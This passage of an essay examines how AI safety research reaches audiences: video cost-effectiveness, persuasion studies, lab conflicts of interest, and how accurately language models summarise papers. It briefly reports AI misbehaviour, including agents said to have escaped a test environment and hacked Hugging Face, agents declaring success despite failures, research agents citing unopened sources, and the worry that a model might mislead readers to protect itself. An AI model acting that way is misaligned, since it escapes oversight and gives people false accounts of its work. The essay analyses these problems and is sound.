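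The estimate is still useful for spotting large differences in raw cost. Abramovitch calculated that a dollar would buy 10 minutes of viewing if people were paid the world's average wage to watch, and about 8 minutes through YouTube advertisements. On his original figures, Miles got three or four times as many minutes per dollar, before any weighting. But the evaluators have an interest in the result. Chen's preface acknowledges that AI safety videos are among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund may do more to support them.

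### An hour of video against an hour of reading

The first AI in Context documentary retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become far more capable than people within a few years. Messinger had expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it had 8.9 million by December 2025. The second documentary was about Grok, xAI's chatbot, calling itself MechaHitler.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
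|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched, as Messinger gives it | $0.11 | $0.39 |

(The rounded totals for the second video give about $0.42.) In Abramovitch and Chen's unit, with all the weights set to 1, the two videos come to about 525 and 144 minutes per dollar. The same team made both at similar cost, so the gap shows that one success does little to predict the next. Messinger had warned before the second video came out that people should expect results closer to the average.

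She compares an hour of watching with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to reach, and they probably think less about what they see, but most of them would never have found the website. She thinks a video hour could reasonably be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of a reading hour. On that basis, the equivalent of one reading hour costs between $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between about $1.20 and $117 for the second.

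Messinger says that even at 1/300, the cost is towards the low end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. That is a reasonable case for continuing if those programmes are worth the money. But the team's estimate of the benefit varies a hundredfold, although it knows its costs to within a few thousand dollars. Messinger also says the team has little information about who is watching or whether the videos change their behaviour, and isn't sure what it wants viewers to do.

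### Does it change what people think, know or do?

Reading about the dangers of AI can change some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and gave their views before and afterwards. They came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident in safety testing. The study was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, one of the main dangers such articles warn about.

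The change in views of AI's effect on society is the more reliable finding, because the researchers asked the same question both times. For safety testing, they asked different questions before and after, without varying which came first, so some of the change may come from the questions. They also could not tell how long either change would last.

Most of the 815 people in the study read neutral articles instead. Half of these readers got versions that described AI systems in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and half got versions that did not. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. An editor may have good reasons to avoid describing AI in human terms, but this experiment suggests that what an article says about the risks affects opinions more in the short term.

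A public event seems to have changed the views of newcomers more than those of experts. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after they heard Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The event included a short talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

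This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend, the results leave out half of the roughly 180 people there, and the speaker co-wrote the study. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it. The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates, perhaps because they understood the question better, or perhaps only because the speaker was confident.

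Older work has similar limits. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, showed people media items about AI and measured how many changed their minds. *Paper summary* describes one of these surveys, in which all participants saw the same item. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, the organisation's founder put the average lasting conversion rate at 22% and the total at about 1.8 million people. The total relies mostly on newspaper circulation figures, which the founder admits may be too high, and assumes that people who come across a newspaper article react like those who read it for a survey.

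None of these studies shows whether people understood the arguments better. Hou and colleagues set a reading test, but they used it to exclude people who hadn't read carefully.

Opinions are also a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to nearly 15,000 people, and measured both participants' attitudes and whether they signed real petitions or gave to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between how much a conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Giving people more information helped to change their attitudes but showed no sign of affecting their behaviour. A conversation that responds to each person is very different from a video, so the size of the effect won't carry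 over to videos, but measuring only attitudes is probably a mistake there too.

There is less research on the medium itself. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written versions of an international relations scenario. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotional reactions, but it didn't. A well-made documentary might do better. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment scheduled for June 2026, randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and records both what they think and whether they sign up to learn new skills. It concerns jobs and the economy, but a channel about AI risk could copy the design.

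A channel could test its documentary by showing it to a random half of a group of volunteers and showing the rest an unrelated film. A month later, it would ask both halves factual questions and offer them an easy way to write to a representative. If 2% of those who saw the unrelated film wrote, the channel would need about 1,140 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4% among those who saw the documentary. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each participant, payments would total about $38,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the first AI in Context video. The real cost would be higher because some people would drop out within the month.

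### Error, exaggeration and party politics

A distiller can correct a web page in minutes, but YouTube doesn't let creators replace a video after uploading it. They can cut a passage or add a note that many viewers won't read. Errors in a script therefore matter more than errors in an article, and the pressure to hold viewers' attention makes scriptwriters more likely to leave out caveats.

A commenter on Messinger's retrospective complained that the AI 2027 video left out important caveats. The commenter said that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' own judgements, and that some critics think the modelling choices largely determine its dates, whatever data go in. Viewers who don't know this can't decide how seriously to take the forecast. Some YouTube viewers also called the video speculative or alarmist. The team has since released a video meant to present the whole argument for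 taking AI risk seriously, which may answer part of the complaint.

Critics also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. The review notes that this doesn't settle whether such stories affect what governments and funders pay attention to. Ministers have limited agendas and budgets, so they may have to choose between the two concerns even if voters can hold both.

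Talking about extinction may also be a poor way to reach people who aren't already interested. *Messages, frames and messengers* cites research by an organisation called Seismic, which found that messages about existential risk did worst in almost every demographic group. This is hard to reconcile with the Harvard event, but people who go to a lecture on human extinction aren't typical.

Messages could also become associated with one political party, which would make laws harder to pass whenever the other party is in power. After the MechaHitler video, some viewers said the channel was too hard on Elon Musk, whose company made Grok, and others said it was too soft. Messinger took the balance of complaints as a good sign. The balance suggests that the video didn't please only one side, but it doesn't show that the video was accurate.

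In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules appealed to all four groups. The story begins with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then turns to OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ends with future catastrophes.

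Focus groups are small, and people's reactions as they listen don't predict how they will vote after hearing an opponent's reply. The story is also a campaign message that puts data centres, chatbots and catastrophe into one sequence, though they have different causes and need different remedies. A communicator can use that order honestly if they tell the audience which parts have happened and which are predictions.

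### When a laboratory explains its own safety work

In its advertisement, OpenAI asks for accuracy, but also for someone to reinforce the company's point of view on safety research, align communications with its broader goals, and identify risks to its reputation. These duties can conflict. Suppose a new training method makes a model deceive users less often in most tests but more often in one. An accurate explanation would include the bad result, but an employee protecting the company's reputation might prefer to leave it in an appendix. The employee would also have a financial reason to do so, because the job comes with shares.

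A company can mislead people in this way without publishing anything false. It can promote the studies in which a safeguard worked, release a disappointing study without a blog post, or let journalists speak only to its most optimistic researchers. A reader who checks each explainer against its paper won't notice the bias, because it lies in which papers the company chose to explain.

Non-profits have conflicts of interest too. CAIS says that it wants to maximise the attention AI safety receives, which gives its staff a reason to favour alarming results over reassuring ones. The two biases sometimes run in opposite directions, so a journalist can learn something by comparing both accounts with the original paper. This comparison doesn't help when outsiders can't see the evidence.

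Companies could reduce the problem by letting the researchers who did a study veto the public text, although those researchers usually own shares as well. A stronger safeguard would be to decide, before an experiment begins, to explain its result publicly whatever it turns out to be. A company could also give an outside writer the data and let them publish without its approval. Officials could then check the company's account against the outside writer's.

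## AI systems as explainers of research

Readers can now give a research paper to a chatbot and ask questions until they understand it. A reader might be a newcomer stuck on a definition, an engineer deciding whether to read the paper, or someone checking a company's account of its own research. How much work this leaves for human distillers depends first on whether the chatbot's explanations are accurate.

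### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a result broader:

- It states a finding about particular people as a fact about a whole group. Linguists call such sentences generics.
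- It moves a result from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample seems to hold everywhere now.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

In one trial, for example, either of two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes. A doctor who read only the summary wouldn't know which doses were tested or that the result covered 26 weeks.

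Peters and Chin-Yee counted broad claims in research summaries written by ten language models. For every 100 medical abstracts, up to 73 more of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries contained a broad claim than the original abstracts did. The difference reached 67 for DeepSeek and 60 for ChatGPT-4o, but never exceeded 20 for the Claude models. When three of the models were compared with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors, the odds of a broad claim were almost five times higher in the models' summaries. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

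These rates measure wording more than error. The study counts a claim as generic only if it is in the present tense, so the overall count mostly reflects tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries that added a broad claim equals the number that switched from past to present. "Coffee does not cause extra heartbeats" is broader than "coffee did not cause extra heartbeats in this trial", but it may also be true. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original text and didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so a careful human distiller who wrote in the present tense would also have failed their test.

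Language models may be poor at judging when a summary overstates research findings. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting research, while the human participants clearly disliked them.

### Research agents in 2026

Companies have since replaced most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven newer systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They were looking for "smoothing", in which a report draws a firmer conclusion than its sources support. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents and another searched them for qualifications and contrary evidence. A model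 then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. The table gives the results for one of their four sets of questions.

| System | Conclusions scored | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 430 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 443 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 445 | 52% | 4% |
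| QUEST (open) | 404 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 435 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 408 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93% | 35% |

The Claude models did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but much worse than GPT-5.6 in this one, so a model that summarises single abstracts faithfully may not combine many papers faithfully.

One recurring fault was combining findings that nobody had tested together. For instance, one report claimed that three techniques would keep very large models fast when used in combination, though its sources had studied each one separately. Answers also tended to be overconfident when the question was which of two approaches looked more promising, which a newcomer choosing a research topic is likely to ask.

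The systems often cited documents they had not opened. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search-result snippets, typically under 600 characters. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match each claim to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone reduced the share nearly as much. Someone who uploads a paper and asks under what conditions its result holds can therefore expect a better answer than someone who asks a general question about the topic.

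The table may overstate the problem, because a model did the scoring. A human scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. But two human scorers gave identical scores only 58% of the time, so people also disagree about how much a summary can leave out.

### Which parts of distillation models can do

Of a distiller's jobs, AI models seem best at fitting an explanation to its reader. They can replace an example from physics with one from economics in seconds, and few human distillers would write a separate version for every reader who asked. Models are less reliable at shortening. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short summaries of papers and found that their length varied widely and that some were harder to read than the abstracts. Very short texts may also teach people less, whoever writes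 them. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), readers learned most consistently from professional news articles about research and least from social-media posts.

Some researchers consider summarisation solved, partly because both people and models acting as judges often prefer models' summaries to human-written ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that model judges can favour their own output, or whichever text comes first.

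To rebuild an argument, a distiller has to notice when it doesn't work. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had six AI agents try to write four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and one recurring problem was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures. Models have improved since, but a distiller that did this would clearly explain a result that doesn't exist.

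Models are at a disadvantage in the steps that involve other people. They can play a beginner, but they already know the material, so they may not get confused where a real one would. They also can't ask the author what an ambiguous sentence meant unless someone arranges it. There is little evidence on whether they are good at choosing which results to explain.

### Whether people learn less

The best evidence for personalized explanations comes from health research. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training first read expert-written summaries of three studies. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Their average comprehension score was 9.0 with the expert summaries and 9.8 with the chatbot. Twenty-seven people did better with the chatbot and 13 did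 worse.

In Chan and colleagues' study, everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Of the 83 people who started, 33 dropped out. Participants also spent time questioning the chatbot, which they couldn't do with an expert's summary. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 writes better summaries than experts. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people understood human-written summaries better than model-written ones but rated the two about equally. In their own study, people's ratings were also unrelated to how much they had understood.

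Personalised summaries did worse in a separate automatic check, in which Chan and colleagues compared the explanations that GPT-5.2 added to its summaries with extracts from the medical literature. The extracts supported 64% of the added claims in ordinary summaries but only 51% when the model also had a profile of the reader. Both figures are probably too low, because five short extracts can't confirm every true statement, but the drop is a reason to be careful with explanations tailored to the reader.

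Other experiments suggest that people learn less when a model finds and combines information for them. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either a model's answer or ordinary web links. Those who used the model gained shallower knowledge. In one experiment, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people judged it without knowing how the writers had done their research. These readers found the model users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of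 their advice, so they had little reason to try hard. A researcher who needs a result for an experiment would probably ask the model harder questions.

People can also do better on a task without learning more from it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 275 participants in which those with an AI assistant scored higher on an exercise. A later supervised test, taken without help, showed that they had learned no more than participants who had never had the assistant.

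Reviews of classroom research are more favourable. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025 that found generally positive effects on achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids and found an average gain in theoretical knowledge of about half a standard deviation. But the results varied so much that the next trial could plausibly find a large benefit or a substantial loss, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

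The value of an AI explanation may depend largely on whether it supplements the source or replaces it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which students who received AI summaries while watching a video did better on a test straight afterwards. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports another experiment, in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Alignment researchers are mostly skilled readers, so a chatbot is likely to help them more when used alongside a paper than instead of it, unless they would otherwise not read the paper at all.

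### Private and public explanations

A private explanation, which a model writes for one person, costs almost nothing, so it suits papers with too few readers for a distiller to cover. A student of infra-Bayesianism can also question the model at any hour, and people may ask a chatbot basic questions that they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

Private explanations also raise the number of readers a human distillation needs before it saves as much time as it took to write. The distillation in the earlier example took 60 hours and needed 15 readers to make up that time. Suppose a chatbot could explain the same paper just as quickly, but each reader needed another hour to check its answers against the original. A distillation that readers could trust without checking would save each of them only that hour, so it would need 60 readers. Many papers that were once worth distilling would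 have too few readers to justify the work.

That calculation leaves out the benefit of people having read the same explanation. If ten researchers learn about natural latents from ten conversations, one may picture a gear and another a gas, and they may not discover for months that they disagree about what the definition requires. With a public explanation, they can use the same example and terms.

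Public explanations are also easier to correct. If a chatbot gives forty people the same wrong account of a theorem, each has to find the mistake alone, and those who do can't warn the others. On a public page, one reader can point it out to everyone. This works only if readers comment, and Topos Institute notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where anyone can comment on a paper, have no comments at all. A named author at least gives critics someone to ask. Wentworth withdrew the phrase "basically proven" after other researchers objected, whereas a chatbot that concedes a point in one conversation may repeat the claim in the next.

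The two kinds of explanation can also support each other. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using either the full documents the reports cited or a file of passages for and against each conclusion. The file was a tenth to a fifth as long but improved the reports at least as much. A distiller could publish a similar file for an important paper, with the paper's conditions, the main objections and a few examples that an expert has checked, and readers could give it to whichever model they use. Topos Institute proposes a related idea for human readers, that authors embed one another's interactive explanations instead of building their own.

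### Tools for alignment researchers and rules for AI text

Alignment researchers wanted this kind of help before it was practical. In 2022, 22 people answered a survey by a group planning to build AI tools for alignment researchers. They spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and talking to colleagues. When asked to assume that the proposed tools would work, many strongly liked the idea of an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that would comment on their drafts. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts written by GPT. One respondent got little out of other people's writing and wanted someone to sit down and explain everything. Another thought the real difficulty was understanding the half-formed ideas of a few people, which tools for digesting a large literature would not address.

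General-purpose chatbots now do much of what the first respondent asked for. They are less useful to the second, because half-formed ideas are often in private documents or not written down at all. The group had planned to keep most of its tools private in case they also sped up the development of more capable AI. That precaution matters less now that anyone can buy a better research assistant from an AI company.

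LessWrong has become stricter about text that models write. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed authors to put it in a labelled, collapsible section, provided the post made sense without it. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site's team introduced special blocks for AI text and announced stricter enforcement outside them. A detector scores each post, and the site automatically rejects those above a threshold, which the team said it would lower. The rule now covers already-approved users as well as new ones. A newcomer's post is still unlikely to be published if it is mostly labelled AI text. The Alignment Forum's posts also appear on LessWrong, so its members probably have to meet the same standard.

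The reasons for the rules concern responsibility as much as quality. In the discussion of *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one person cared less about a text if its author might later say they hadn't really thought it through. Raemon, who helps run the site, was more worried about moderators' time. In Raemon's view, an AI-written post must be true, and moderators must be able to tell easily that it is.

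A distiller can comply by using a model to look for gaps and test examples, then writing the text personally. Complying is harder for someone who dictates a draft and has a model tidy the sentences, because the wording could trigger the detector even if the ideas and the checking are entirely human. A detector also doesn't measure how careful an explanation is, so someone still has to check human-written posts.

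### More results than people can read

AI systems are also producing research that needs explaining. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work from an Anthropic fellowship in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the scores. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers who contributed ideas received $150.

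The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed.

There were too many methods to rerun by hand, so each agent had to write a "mini-paper" before training began. It gave the motivation, related work, data and training objective, and the agent couldn't change it once the result was in. A second model compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected it if the two differed or if it left out anything needed to repeat the work, which is a stricter check than most human authors face. But a paper written before the experiment can't explain why the method worked, which is what a researcher would most want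 to know before trusting it on a larger model.

Reading 150 mini-papers at half an hour each would take a person 75 hours, or about two working weeks. Here they can skip most of them by using benchmark scores to find the few worth reading. Much alignment work has no such score. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, since flawed human judgment can let errors through. Human understanding is therefore likely to become the scarcer input first in conceptual work, where people have to follow an argument to judge it.

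Mathematics has a similar problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Reading them at 6 hours each would take one person more than two working years. Software can confirm a proof written in a formal language, but mathematicians also want to know which idea made it work and where else it might apply. William Thurston made this point in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had made mathematicians uneasy mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and much less because they doubted it.

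Models can also explain the new results, so explanations may become as plentiful as the results. A human distiller would then be most useful for deciding which few results deserve the field's attention, noticing when many papers rely on the same trick, and checking that the explanation of that trick is right.

### When a model explains research on models

Many alignment papers study the systems that people now use to explain papers. If someone asks Claude to explain a study in which Claude deceived its users, the explanation might contain ordinary mistakes. Training might also have inclined Claude to play down its developer's failures. The possibility that worries alignment researchers most is that Claude might mislead the reader to protect itself. None of the studies above tested for either kind of bias.

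A reader without much expertise can still ask the AI system for the passage behind each claim, confirm that the passage exists and that the numbers match, and compare the explanation with the paper's own list of limitations. Checking citations alone won't show what the explanation leaves out, even if every source supports part of the conclusion.

Other questions need an independent expert:

- whether the experiment supports the paper's conclusion at all
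- whether the code did what the paper describes
- whether work that neither the paper nor the model mentions points the other way

A second model is a weaker check than it looks. In Chen and colleagues' study, the same model proposed the methods, wrote the papers and inspected the code. If a reader then asked it to explain the winning method, the same blind spot could go unnoticed at all four stages. A model from another company would be a somewhat better check, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between two of them is only modest evidence.

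Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether AI models favour their own developer when they explain research. They would take papers that report bad results for one company's model and make a copy of each that names a rival's model instead. The papers would have to be unpublished or invented, so that the models couldn't recognise the originals. Each model would explain both versions, and experts who couldn't see the names would count the caveats each explanation left out. If a model left out more when the bad results were attributed to its own developer's model, readers would have a strong reason to use another source for explanations of that company's safety research.
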